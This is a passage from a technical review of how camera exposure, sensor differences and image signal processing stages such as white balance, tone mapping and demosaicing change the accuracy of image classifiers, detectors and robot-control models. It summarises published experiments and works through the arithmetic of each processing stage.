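Auto exposure usually adjusts the image to a medium average brightness over the part of the frame it measures. If a bright screen is in a dark room and the dark surroundings fill much of that area, the camera lengthens the exposure and the screen comes out too bright. This could have happened here, because the researchers cropped the displayed picture out of a larger frame.

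Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, tested how the area a camera measures to set exposure affects car detection. They generated city street scenes, simulated a car camera's sensor and trained a network to find the cars. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cars and false alarms. The network scored 0.79 when exposure depended on the area in front of the car, but 0.71 when it depended on the brightest part of the whole image, such as the sky, because much of the street was too dark. Training on the darker images didn't help, so those images seem to have contained less usable information. A dark room would cause the opposite error, making the picture too bright.

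Other evidence suggests that the dark room isn't the whole explanation. Switching on the lamps changed auto-exposure accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points across four models, although the lamps may have been dim compared with the television. The phones in the five-phone experiment also photographed a screen in a darkened room, presumably with auto exposure, and MobileNetV2 classified 59% to 64% of their images correctly. Photographing a screen in the dark therefore doesn't always ruin accuracy, although the comparison is loose because the images and scoring rules were different.

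Baek and colleagues instead argue that auto exposure suits human taste and that models need something different. They found that the settings that worked best for models sometimes produced photographs so light that people would struggle to recognise the object. This would be hard to explain if auto exposure's only problem were making pictures too bright.

### Printed pictures

In 2025, Baek and colleagues replaced the television with prints of the 1,000 test pictures on A4-sized plastic banners. They fixed the camera 28 cm away and used six lighting options that varied the strength and direction of two lamps. Under each lighting option, they photographed every picture with the same 27 manual settings and took five auto-exposure shots. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

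Auto-exposure accuracy averaged 34.2% over twelve models, even lower than the 59.8% on the screen, so a large loss does not require a glowing screen. Accuracy was 17.6% for ResNet-50, 21.8% for EfficientNet-B0 and 62.8% for DINOv2-g.

Lighting again made little difference under auto exposure, but the results were consistently poor. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on both datasets. Its accuracy was 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints. Accuracy on the prints ranged only from 34.9% to 39.4% across the six lighting options.

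On the prints, auto exposure beat the average manual setting for all twelve models, and the average manual setting reached only 12.0% for ResNet-50. Much of this reversal seems to come from manual photographs that were too dark to use. The prints reflected far less light than the television emitted, so a shutter speed of 1/1,000 of a second was usually much too fast.

Across the nine settings with a shutter speed of 1/1,000 of a second, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, averaged about 42.5% accuracy on the screen but 0.6% on the prints, hardly better than guessing among 200 categories. On the prints, it averaged about 13.5% across the 18 settings with slower shutter speeds. Auto exposure reached 13.1%, so it was about as good as an arbitrary choice among those slower settings.

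The low accuracy on prints isn't all due to exposure. Even with the best tested setting for each picture, ResNet-50 reached only 63.1%, compared with 92.4% on the screen. Printing, uneven light and the short distance may all have contributed, or a better exposure may have been between the tested settings.

Comparing settings on the same prints can still separate the effect of exposure from these other problems. The researchers chose the one fixed setting that worked best on average across all twelve models and both datasets. With it, ResNet-50 scored 38.2% on the prints and DINOv2-g scored 82.5%, both about 20 percentage points higher than under auto exposure. On the screen, the gap between auto exposure and the best setting was 48 points for ResNet-50.

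The 48-point drop is probably larger than auto exposure would cause with ordinary objects, but some of the drop remained when the camera photographed prints instead of a screen. Neither figure is a good estimate for phones, because both come from one Canon camera, and a phone that merges several frames may lose less detail in very dark and very bright areas. The scenes were also flat, as in the phone experiments. Still, the results are a reason to test exposure on the actual device and to consider letting the model help choose the settings.

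### Raw images from nine phones

Kim and colleagues used the raw images from the nine-phone collection described earlier to look for the effect of the hardware. They trained models on one phone's raw images and tested them on the other phones'. The average drop ranged from 31.74% to 56.41%, depending on the test phone. With processed pictures, the range was 13.3% to 33.6%. Processing therefore seems to make the phones' pictures more alike overall, even though it differs between phones.

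These drops are probably relative, like those for processed pictures, because a drop of 56.41 percentage points would put a model that starts at 64% accuracy below random guessing.

The drops on raw images don't isolate the sensor's effect, because skipping the phone's processing also skips two simple corrections that make devices comparable, one for black level and one for colour.

The black level, a sensor's reading in darkness, and the maximum value differ between sensors and even between colour channels, according to *Technique Report of CVPR 2024 PBDL Challenges* (2024). The usual correction is:

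corrected value = (reading − black level) / (maximum − black level)

Suppose two 10-bit sensors report 64 and 16 in darkness. Without correction, a black wall is four times as bright in one raw image as in the other. Subtracting each sensor's dark value makes both zero. A model trained on uncorrected images can come to depend on such an offset, even though it contains no information about the scene. Kim and colleagues don't mention correcting for it.

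The raw images also lack white balance, so they usually look greenish. How greenish depends on the sensor's filters and the light. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained a model on white-balanced images and tested it on images without white balance. Accuracy fell by 56.0%, about as much as in the worst case with raw images. The two tests aren't equivalent, because that model had never seen unbalanced colours, but a difference in colour scaling alone can cause a drop this large.

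The phones' exposure may have differed too. Raw values rise with exposure time and gain, and nothing in the description of the experiment shows that the phones used matching settings.

Researchers who transfer models between sensors often subtract the black level first. *High Dynamic Range Video Reconstruction from Single-Exposure Raw Sequences* (2026) describes a video-processing model that worked on footage from a new Sony sensor without retraining, and credits this correction with minimising hardware differences. The paper did not test classification. *RAWild* (2026) trains an object detector for unfamiliar cameras on raw images simulated using the measured colour sensitivities of 28 cameras. It also subtracts the black level first.

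A better version of the nine-phone test would match the exposures, correct the black levels and apply the same demosaicing and white-balance methods to every phone's raw images. The remaining drop would come mostly from noise, the lens and the filters. It would probably be smaller than 31.74% to 56.41%, but the existing results don't show by how much.

### Changing one part of the sensor at a time

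For their street scenes, Liu and colleagues used a simulation to change one part of the sensor and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with real phones.

The sensor's colour filters hardly affected the scores. The researchers compared a monochrome sensor, one with red, green and blue filters, and one with mostly clear filters and some red ones. They trained models on 10-bit raw images from each type and tested them on all three, and all nine scores were between 0.786 and 0.795. But cars are recognisable by their shape, and the researchers suggest that colour might matter more for objects such as traffic lights.

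Bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels the sensor can report, made a large difference. With red, green and blue filters on the sensor, a network trained on 10-bit raw images scored 0.79 on 10-bit images and 0.21 on 8-bit images. A car in the shade on a bright street occupies only the lowest few levels, and an 8-bit sensor has a quarter as many levels as a 10-bit one. Training on 8-bit images raised the 8-bit score only to 0.38, so the mismatch between training and test images explained only part of the drop. With a monochrome sensor, networks scored 0.79 when trained and tested at the same bit depth, whether 8 or 10 bits, but 0.62 or 0.72 when the depths differed.

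The researchers varied pixel size from 1.5 to 6 micrometres while keeping the sensor the same size, so larger pixels produced coarser images. Networks trained with large pixels worked well on images from pixels half as wide, but networks trained with small pixels did poorly on coarser images.

This simulation is from 2019 and covers one network and one kind of object, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to phone classifiers. But it does show that some hardware differences matter more than others, since the choice of filters hardly changed the scores even though it changed the raw values a great deal.

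### A camera with too little contrast

A simpler problem with cheap cameras on circuit boards is that their pictures can have low contrast. Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*, connected a low-cost OV7670 camera to a programmable chip whose neural network detects zebra crossings. The network was trained on photographs that use the full range from black to white, but the camera's pictures covered only a narrow band of greys.

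Mali reduced the contrast of 524 dashcam frames in software to match the camera, and the network's accuracy was 47.7%. Always answering "crossing" would have scored 55.7%, because 292 of the frames contained one, so the network was no longer useful. On 115 street photographs with the same contrast reduction, accuracy was 67.0%.

Mali then added a contrast stage before the network. It finds the 25th-darkest and 25th-brightest of the 4,800 pixels in the shrunken image and stretches the values between them towards the full range. Ignoring the most extreme pixels keeps a lamp or a dark corner from determining the result. A limit on the stretch stops faint texture on a plain surface from looking like stripes.

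With this stage, accuracy rose to 78.2% on the dashcam frames and 78.3% on the street photographs. Accuracy on the unaltered images was about 79% in both sets, so the stretch recovered nearly all of the loss. Across nine simulated camera problems, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, average accuracy rose less, from 70.7% to 76.9%.

The recovery was possible because low contrast squeezes the grey levels together but mostly keeps them in order, so they are easy to stretch back. The same stage couldn't restore print on a bottle label that overexposure had turned completely white. The accuracy figures come from frames altered in software. Mali ran the system on the live camera but did not measure its accuracy there.

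## How much does the image signal processor change the answer?

Processing the same raw image differently can change the model's answer. Cidon and colleagues processed the same raw files with two desktop programs, and MobileNetV2 was right with one program and wrong with the other on 14.11% of the images. Kim and colleagues removed single stages from a processing chain, and accuracy fell by about half when they left out white balance or tone mapping. Neither experiment used the processor inside a phone, because phone makers don't let outsiders run it on files of their choice. How far these figures apply to phones depends on how differently phones carry out each stage.

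### What each stage does to the numbers

The ISP first subtracts the black level and rescales the result. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the black level can change with the ISO setting, so one fixed number may not be right for every photograph. Suppose a 10-bit sensor reports 64 in darkness but the ISP subtracts only 60. A black surface then has a value of 4 / (1,023 − 60), or about 0.004, which appears as 13 instead of 0 on the final 8-bit scale because a later stage strongly brightens dark values. The factors the ISP uses to brighten the corners of the image also change slightly from frame to frame.

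Demosaicing comes next. At a pixel with a red filter, the simplest estimate of green is the average of the four nearest green readings:

G = (G_up + G_down + G_left + G_right) / 4

Nearly every method gives the same result on a plain surface, but the results differ at an edge. If three of the green readings are 0.80 and the fourth, across the edge, is 0.20, the average is 0.65. A method that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours would return a value close to 0.80.

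*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) tested a network that predicts image-quality scores on images from a demosaicing method that was not in its training data. The network's errors increased, but its predictions stayed reliable. Classifiers may be even less affected, because most of the differences between demosaicing methods are only a pixel or two wide, and shrinking the photograph averages many of them away. When a model reads small print in the full-size image, those differences remain.

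Noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

x′ = Σ w_q x_q / Σ w_q

Here x_q is the value of neighbour q, and w_q is usually larger for neighbours that are close and similar. With nine equal weights, independent noise falls to a third of its original strength, but so does the contrast of a line one pixel wide. Some ISPs run this stage before tone mapping, some after and some at both points.

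White balance multiplies each colour channel by a gain. To set the gains, the ISP usually has to estimate the colour of the light from the picture. The grey-world method assumes that the scene is grey on average, so the red gain is the mean green value divided by the mean red value. The white-patch method assumes that the brightest area is white and uses the maximum values instead. If a bottle with a white label stands in front of a red curtain, grey-world lowers the red gain too much and gives the label a blue-green tint, while white-patch can keep the label white.

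Two phones can also produce different colours when both have estimated the light correctly. Commercial systems often aim for pleasing colours instead of neutral ones, as *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) explains. The same paper points out that consistent colour is difficult even within one phone, because its cameras have different sensors.

The colour-correction matrix then converts the sensor's own colours into a standard colour space, which compensates for differences in colour filters, as *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* (2023) explains. Each output channel is a weighted sum of the three input channels:

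(R′, G′, B′) = M × (R, G, B), where M is a 3 × 3 matrix

Many cameras then apply a table that maps each colour to a more attractive one. Specialists tune the table by eye, sometimes with separate adjustments for skin tones.

Tone mapping applies a curve to the brightness values. A common one, the Reinhard curve, is x / (1 + x) in its simplest form. It hardly changes a dark value of 0.05 but reduces a bright value of 4 to 0.8. ISPs can also use different curves in different parts of a picture, so the same bottle can look lighter or darker depending on its surroundings.

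Gamma encoding then gives more of the available levels to dark tones. For the sRGB colour space, which most ordinary photographs use, the formula is:

- 12.92x, if x is 0.0031308 or less
- 1.055x^(1/2.4) − 0.055, if x is larger

The ISP multiplies the result by 255 and rounds it to get an 8-bit value.

Sharpening increases the difference between a pixel and its surroundings:

x′ = x + a(x − blurred x)

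If a pixel's value is 0.60, the blurred average around it is 0.50 and the strength a is 1, sharpening raises it to 0.70. Sharpening makes edges clearer but also amplifies any remaining noise.

### One pixel processed in different ways

The table shows how a pixel with linear values of (0.10, 0.20, 0.08) for red, green and blue changes under two sets of white-balance gains, and when the ISP skips a stage. Linear values are proportional to the light that the sensor recorded. The example omits the colour matrix, tone curve and sharpening to keep the arithmetic short.

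| Processing | Linear values after the gains | Final 8-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.12) | (124, 124, 97) |
| Gains of 1.6, 1.0 and 2.2 | (0.16, 0.20, 0.176) | (111, 124, 116) |
| No white balance | (0.10, 0.20, 0.08) | (89, 124, 80) |
| First set of gains, no gamma encoding | (0.20, 0.20, 0.12) | (51, 51, 31) |

The first set of gains makes the pixel yellowish, and the second makes it a slightly greenish grey. The second set has a lower red gain and a higher blue gain, as a camera would choose under a warmer lamp.

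A colour matrix can widen this gap. Suppose it is:

- R′ = 1.6R − 0.4G − 0.2B
- G′ = −0.3R + 1.5G − 0.2B
- B′ = −0.6G + 1.6B

The weights in each row of the matrix add up to 1, so greys stay grey. After gamma encoding, the two versions become (128, 128, 76) and (105, 128, 112). The red values now differ by 23 steps instead of 13, and the blue values by 36 instead of 19. The matrix makes colours more vivid, which also increases the difference caused by white balance.

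These changes are large compared with the single step that was enough to turn "water bottle" into "bubble" in the linear example. Suppose every pixel has the values in the first row of the table and each colour channel has the same mix of weights as before. Switching to the second set of gains lowers red by 13 steps, which lowers the margin by about 0.26, and raises blue by 19 steps, which raises the margin by about 0.37. The two effects partly cancel, but if the blue weights had the opposite signs, the margin would fall by about 0.63, more than 12 times the bottle's margin of 0.05.

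### Two programs, the same raw files

To test different processing on real photographs, Cidon and colleagues converted raw files from the Samsung Galaxy S10 and the iPhone XR with both Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, a free image-processing program. They saved both versions as PNG files, which lose no detail, so compression couldn't affect the comparison. They kept MobileNetV2's weights fixed.

Accuracy was 49.96% with Photoshop and 54.75% with ImageMagick, a difference of 4.79 percentage points. Instability was 14.11%, about three times that difference. If each raw file counts as one scene, these figures imply that switching from Photoshop to ImageMagick corrected the model's answer on about 9.5% of the files and made a correct answer wrong on about 4.7%.

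The 14.11% is more fairly compared with the instability for an average pair of phones, which was only 6% to 10% even though lenses, sensors and compression also differed. The two programs therefore probably differ more than the ISPs in two typical phones do. The 14.11% is also close to the 14% to 17% instability across five phones, and the paper concludes that ISP differences may explain a large part of the five-phone result, but this compares two programs with five phones.

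This is plausible because the programs have different purposes. Photoshop normally applies Adobe's colour profile, tone curve and sharpening to make an attractive photograph. The paper doesn't list the settings for either program, so it is unclear which stage changed the labels.

The test could also miss some differences between phones. Both programs start from the phone's raw file, so the comparison can't include any processing the phone did before saving it.

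A second experiment by the same team suggests a smaller role for the ISP. The Samsung phone and the iPhone each saved a JPEG and a raw file, and the researchers converted all the raw files with ImageMagick, so both phones' images went through the same conversion software without lossy compression. Instability between the phones fell by only 11.5%, presumably in relative terms. It should have fallen sharply if differences in processing were the main reason for changed labels.

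There are several possible explanations for this small improvement:

- The sensors and lenses may account for most of the difference between these two phones.
- The raw files may already have contained some of each phone's processing. Raw files also often store the phone's own white-balance estimate, which a converter can apply.
- A photograph with a small margin can change label for many reasons, so removing one difference may leave it unstable because of another.
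- The phone may have merged several frames for the JPEG but saved only one in the raw file. The converted picture would then have more noise, which could cancel some of the benefit.

The two experiments show that processing alone can change many labels, and that using one converter for both phones doesn't make their pictures interchangeable. They don't establish what share of the instability comes from the ISP.

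### Changing one stage at a time

To find which stages matter most, Kim and colleagues trained a model on images from a six-stage software chain, then changed one stage at a time in the test images. The table lists every change they tried. "Omitted" means they skipped the stage.

| Stage | Processing in training | Changes in testing | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | FBDD, which works before demosaicing | Omitted, or a wavelet method | Accuracy fell; size shown only in a chart |
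| Demosaicing | PPG, which follows edges | Pixel binning, or AHD, another edge-following method | Accuracy fell; size shown only in a chart |
| White balance | Grey-world | Omitted, or white-patch | Fell 56.0% when omitted |
| Colour space | sRGB | Omitted, or ProPhoto, which covers more colours | Accuracy fell; size shown only in a chart |
| Tone | sRGB gamma encoding | Omitted, or gamma encoding plus tone equalisation | Fell 49.2% when omitted |
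| Compression | JPEG at quality 85 | Omitted, or JPEG at quality 50 | Accuracy fell; size shown only in a chart |

The wavelet method splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and shrinks the weak ones, which are more likely to be noise. Pixel binning combines neighbouring sensor pixels into one colour pixel, which lowers the resolution. Tone equalisation spreads brightness values more evenly over the available range.

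Changes to white balance and tone caused large drops in accuracy for every type of phone in the test. If the percentages reported for these drops are relative, as they seem to be elsewhere in the paper, a model with 64% accuracy would fall to about 28% without white balance and 33% without the tone stage.

Leaving out a processing stage changes the image much more than any normal difference between phones does. Every phone balances colours and encodes brightness before it saves an ordinary photograph. In the pixel example, leaving out gamma encoding lowers red and green by 73 steps, while changing the white-balance gains shifts no channel by more than 19.

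Replacing grey-world white balance with white-patch, or one demosaicing method with another, is closer to what happens when someone changes phones than omitting a stage is. The paper gives no exact figures for these replacements, although such figures would have been more useful than those for omitted stages. The team also didn't vary sharpening.

In earlier work, Buckler and colleagues measured very small losses when they removed the colour stages, but they retrained their neural networks on images processed the new way. *ISP4ML* (2019) also compared networks trained with and without an ISP. These studies show what a network can learn to handle, but an app installed on a new phone usually keeps its old weights.

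### More realistic white-balance mistakes

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, tested incorrect white balance, where the camera corrects for the wrong colour of light. This is a milder problem than missing white balance. They made ten versions of each colour photograph in the ImageNet validation set, using five colour temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin and two styles of colour finishing, which gave 491,010 test images.

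Afifi and Brown imitated white-balance errors using 1,797 correctly balanced pictures, each of which also existed in ten other renderings. For every ImageNet photograph, they found pictures with similar colours and copied how those colours changed from the correct version to each rendering. Multiplying the channels of a finished photograph by new gains wouldn't imitate the errors accurately, because the camera has already applied curves and colour tables after white balance. Afifi and Brown's formula uses the red, green and blue values along with their products and squares, so it can reproduce some of the bends in those curves.

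| Fixed classifier | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.2 points |
| VGG-16 | 10.4 points |
| VGG-19 | 10.2 points |
| GoogLeNet | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | 10.9 points |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in all six networks, and the larger ResNet-101 lost only slightly less than ResNet-50. Instability is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, so a typical changed version must have changed whether the answer was correct for at least 10% of the photographs.

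Two networks that label every part of a street or indoor scene lost less accuracy. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell by 2.4 percentage points for one and 2.6 for the other. This may be because large areas such as walls, roads and sky are easy to recognise from their position and shape.

The drop of 10 to 11 points is a better estimate of the effect of a serious white-balance mistake than the 56.0% from leaving the stage out. It is still probably too high for an ordinary change of phone, because the range of 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin runs from warm indoor light to bluish shade, and two phones pointed at the same scene should usually agree more closely than that. However, the average includes some versions that were close to the correct colours, so the strongest colour casts must have caused drops of more than 10 points.

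### A 2026 test with robots

*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's next movements. It kept the models fixed, changed one processing factor at a time, and measured how often a simulated robot completed its task. A robot can look again and correct itself, so these success rates aren't comparable to a classifier's accuracy.

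For tone, the researchers changed contrast around a mid-grey brightness of 0.18:

L′ = σ(logit(0.18) + c × (logit(L) − logit(0.18)))

L is the original brightness, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts the result back to a value between 0 and 1. Setting c to 1 leaves the picture unchanged, a lower value flattens it, and a higher value adds contrast. For example, a dark brightness of 0.05 becomes about 0.08 when c is 0.65 and about 0.006 when c is 2.5.

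| Model | Default tone | c = 0.05 | c = 0.65 | c = 2.5 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI0 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| PI0.5 | 97.1% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-PI | 97.7% | 21.9% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 51.6% |
| WM4A-Cosmos | 91.0% | 1.4% | 86.3% | 74.8% | 33.2% |
| WM4A-Wan | 93.8% | 0.1% | 13.2% | 56.9% | 10.7% |

Moderate changes hardly affected the first three models. The two WM4A models, which are built on video-generation networks, were more sensitive. A slight loss of contrast left WM4A-Cosmos's performance mostly intact but cut WM4A-Wan's success rate from 93.8% to 13.2%. The same difference in processing can therefore affect two models very differently, even if their success rates on normal images are nearly the same.

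White balance mattered much less. On a second simulated benchmark, the researchers tinted the picture in eight directions, by almost as much as the difference between daylight and an incandescent bulb. Success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the default for both models tested. Each figure comes from 650 runs, so chance could explain changes of that size. Perhaps these models rely on shape and position because they handle a small set of objects and don't choose among 1,000 categories.

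Brightening the image hurt PI0.5 much more than darkening it. The model succeeded in 96.4% of runs when the researchers divided the raw values by eight, but in only 34.5% when they multiplied them by eight. Darkening keeps most of the differences between objects, while strong brightening pushes many pixels to the maximum value.

Some results for another model, Qwen3-OFT, are hard to believe. Its success rate fell from 97.8% to about 16% after almost any change, including a mild loss of contrast. Yet in a test that darkened the raw image and then restored its brightness, it scored 96.7% after 64-fold darkening and 16.2% after 32-fold darkening. A model that succeeds after the more severe darkening should also succeed after the milder one, so a fault in the test may explain the low scores.

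Liu and colleagues also simulated the raw images, reconstructing them from finished computer graphics with all three colours at every pixel. The experiment therefore had no demosaicing errors, lens effects or secret adjustments by a phone maker. It is still useful recent evidence about fixed models, because it separates tone, colour and brightness more cleanly than any test with phones has.

### Merged frames and recognised scenes

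Phone processing has also moved further from a fixed list of stages. Many phones start capturing frames when the camera app opens and keep the latest ones in memory. When the user presses the button, the phone chooses a frame from about that moment as the base, aligns other frames with it and merges them. Delbracio and colleagues give the example of a 300-millisecond exposure made from five 60-millisecond frames.

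Averaging five perfectly aligned frames cuts independent noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This should make repeated photographs from one phone more alike. But if an object moves during the burst, the frames no longer match, and merging them leaves either some blur or more noise in that area. Two phones may also use different numbers of frames, exposure times and base frames.

For scenes with a wide range of brightness, the phone can mix short, medium and long exposures. In a photo of a bottle in front of a window, the window may come mainly from a short exposure and the bottle from a long one. No single tone curve describes the result, because the phone sets the mix separately for each area.

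Cidon and colleagues note that phones may also process an image differently depending on the object and its surroundings. If one phone recognises a plate of food and makes its colours more vivid, while another treats it as an ordinary indoor scene, that small difference in recognition changes the colours across the whole picture. This is also a reason to be cautious about experiments with computer screens, because a phone may not process a picture of a backpack on a screen as it would a real backpack.

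Portrait modes blur the background in software because a phone's small lens opening can't do so optically. A classifier that uses the background as a clue, such as a kitchen behind a bottle, may then get less information from it.

Separating these effects requires the individual raw frames, which ordinary camera apps don't usually save. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) describes a purpose-built app that locks ISO, exposure and focus and records 42 raw frames in two seconds. Researchers could merge these frames in several ways and count how often the model's label changes.

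### Generated detail

Generative models create new image content instead of only adjusting recorded values. *LAION-Mobile* reported that current flagship phones generate texture, and researchers are also testing generative models as replacements for the whole ISP. Many of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the input. *Visual Autoregressive Priors for RAW-to-sRGB Image Signal Processing* (2026) describes ISPDiffuser, a diffusion model that reconstructs a greyscale picture and then adds colour.

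Invented detail should matter little to a classifier that shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels across, because shrinking removes most fine texture. It could matter much more to an app that reads labels, counts spots on a leaf or examines skin. When the phone redraws a blurred "8" as a sharp "3", the app gets a clear but wrong reading. A method that starts from different random noise each time can also produce two different pictures from the same raw file.

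In the same paper's diagnostic experiments, however, the remaining errors were mostly shifts in brightness, contrast and white balance, so texture may not be the main problem. These shifts resemble the changes that caused the largest losses in Kim and colleagues' work, although they were presumably much smaller than those from leaving out a stage. A neural ISP could therefore produce convincing detail and still change a classifier's answer by slightly altering colour or tone.

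There appear to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often frame merging, scene recognition or generated detail on phones changes a fixed classifier's labels. The two-converter experiment dates from 2020 and used phones released in 2018 and 2019. Frame merging should make newer phones' pictures less noisy and therefore more consistent, but scene-dependent processing could make them less consistent.

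## Can a model work without the usual image processing?

A model can work without the usual image processing if its training images were processed in the same way as the images it will receive. In a 2017 study, a classifier retrained on pictures that had gone through only two processing stages mislabelled 7.2% of the test pictures, compared with 6.3% for the original pictures. But small models tend to lose more accuracy than large ones without the usual processing, and a model trained on one sensor's raw images may do badly on another's.

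A company that designs a camera and its model together can train the model on images without white balance. The model will then usually lose much less accuracy than the 56.0% that Kim and colleagues measured with a model that was not retrained.

### Running the pipeline backwards

Training a classifier takes many labelled images, and nearly all labelled collections contain finished photographs. Buckler and colleagues therefore wrote a program that turns finished photographs into approximate raw images. It undoes the tone curve and colour changes, adds sensor noise back and keeps one colour value per pixel. It can then apply any chosen processing stages in the normal order. For a photograph of a colour chart, the reconstructed raw image differed from the real one by about 1% per pixel on average.

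The researchers tested eight vision programs. Five were neural networks: three classifiers for 32 × 32 pixel images, an object detector and a face-identification system. The other three used hand-designed rules to estimate movement between frames, depth from two views, or three-dimensional shape from a set of photographs. The researchers retrained the networks for each version of the pipeline, starting from existing weights.

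Removing the colour stages hardly mattered. The largest effect on a classifier was a rise in errors from 6.3% to 6.6%. Demosaicing and gamma encoding mattered much more:

- Without demosaicing, the error of the movement program rose from 0.227 to 0.448. Neighbouring pixels in a raw image have different colour filters, so even a plain red wall becomes a pattern of bright and dark dots, which hand-designed rules can mistake for detail.
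- Without gamma encoding, the program for three-dimensional shape couldn't find enough matching points to produce a result. Most brightness values in a natural scene are low and a few are very high, so details in the dark areas are hard to pick out until gamma encoding spreads them apart.

The classifiers also did worse without demosaicing. The drop would probably be smaller with full-size photographs, because they contain much more detail than the 32 × 32 pictures.

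Some of the smaller differences are due to chance. The face-identification system's error rate fell from 8.65% to 8.13% without gamma encoding, but when the researchers trained the system ten times on the original pictures, its error rate varied between 8.22% and 10.35%.

### ImageNet with and without an ISP

In *ISP4ML*, researchers led by a team at the chip designer Arm applied the same idea to all of ImageNet. They converted the photographs to simulated raw images with a wide brightness range, using noise and colour settings measured on a Sony sensor. They then ran these images through a software model of a full ISP. They trained some networks on the raw images and others on the processed ones, and tested each network on the kind of image it was trained on.

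Full processing improved the accuracy of MobileNets by 7.0 percentage points on average, with gains between 4.6 and 12.2 points. Accuracy rose from 67.45% to 71.01% for ResNet-50 and from 70.07% to 72.34% for the larger ResNet-101.

Most of the MobileNets' gain came from tone mapping. Adding it with black-level subtraction, which only shifts every value by the same amount, improved accuracy by 5.8 points. Noise reduction added 0.27 points to the raw results and 0.09 to the processed ones, both within the normal variation between trained models. It sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because it also blurred useful detail.

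Tone mapping helps even though it adds no information and a network could learn a similar curve for itself. The researchers tested this by raising every pixel value in a set of small pictures to a power, up to the tenth. The tenth power turns a value of 0.5 into about 0.001, so most pixel values end up close to black, but taking the tenth root restores the original. A network trained and tested on the tenth-power pictures still lost 3.7 points of accuracy. The simulated raw images were even more heavily concentrated near black.

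Some of the gap may come from training methods designed for ordinary images. Training on raw images was unstable until the team adjusted batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Better training methods for raw images might narrow the gap further.

### Why small models need more help

The Arm team suggests that larger networks can adapt more easily to unfamiliar kinds of image. That makes sense, because a network trained on raw images has to use some of its weights to deal with colour casts and uneven brightness. The smallest MobileNet in the test had 0.47 million weights, compared with 44.5 million in ResNet-101.

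Processing removed about 11% of ResNet-50's errors but only 8% of ResNet-101's, so the gap shrank by more than we would expect if the better model just had fewer errors left to correct. This comparison covers only two ResNets, and it doesn't mean that every large network will learn well from raw images.

### What simulated raw images leave out

A simulated raw image can't contain more detail than the photograph it came from. The original camera has already smoothed away noise, lost detail in overexposed areas and rounded the values to 8 bits. Both studies could therefore measure what a model loses without processing, but not what it might gain from information that a real ISP throws away.

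The simulation also makes the ISP's task easier than it is on a phone. In *ISP4ML*, the software ISP corrected colour errors that the researchers had added with known settings. A phone has to estimate the colour of the light, and its estimate is sometimes wrong.

To check their results, the Arm team took 4,000 real raw photographs of 50 objects with the Sony sensor. They report that full processing improved accuracy by 5.0 points on average and tone mapping by 3.1. In their detailed results, however, full processing raised average accuracy across four MobileNets from 6.4% to 9.2%, a gain of 2.8 points, or 6.4 points when the right label only had to be among the model's top five. One of the four models was slightly more accurate on raw images. Because accuracy was so low, the test supports the finding that processing helps, but not the size of the improvement.

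### Detectors trained on real raw images

Researchers now have several labelled collections of real raw photographs for object detection. *RAWild* compared detectors trained on them with and without standard processing. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 1, for detectors built on ResNet-50 and on Swin Transformer, a newer type of network.

| Photographs | ResNet-50, raw | ResNet-50, processed | Swin, raw | Swin, processed |
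|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW, 12-bit, normal light | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| LOD, 16-bit, low light | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AODRAW, 14-bit, varied weather and light | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ROD, 24-bit | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Processing made little difference in normal light but a large difference in the more difficult collections. This fits the results on tone mapping, because a 24-bit image can cover a very wide range of brightness, with most values close to black. The Swin detector's performance also dropped more than ResNet-50's on three of the four collections, so a newer network doesn't necessarily perform better on raw images.

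*RAW-Adapter* reports a different result on the same low-light photographs. One detector scored 0.585 on raw images and 0.584 on processed ones, and another scored 0.577 on raw images and 0.539 on processed ones. The models' starting weights may explain the disagreement. The *RAWild* experiments started with a complete pre-trained detector, probably trained on ordinary photographs. In *RAW-Adapter*, only the part that extracts features from the image was pre-trained.

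Choosing starting weights is a general problem for models that use raw images. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on raw object detection, notes that weights learned from ordinary photographs are clearly mismatched to raw input. Training from scratch avoids the mismatch, but *RAW-Adapter* warns that it can severely reduce accuracy. Training data is also scarce, as the raw datasets PASCALRAW and LOD have only 4,259 and 2,230 images. *ReRAW* (2025) addresses the shortage by converting a large labelled collection of driving photographs into imitation raw images for a particular sensor. Detectors trained from scratch on these and real raw images did better than detectors pre-trained on ordinary photographs and then adjusted.

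### A camera in a capsule

Skipping the ISP is most attractive when a device has very little power and the same company controls the camera and the model. One example is a swallowable capsule that photographs the small intestine. Its battery may run out before it gets all the way through. In *Smart Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Bause, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise which organ the capsule is in, so that it can save power until it reaches the small intestine.

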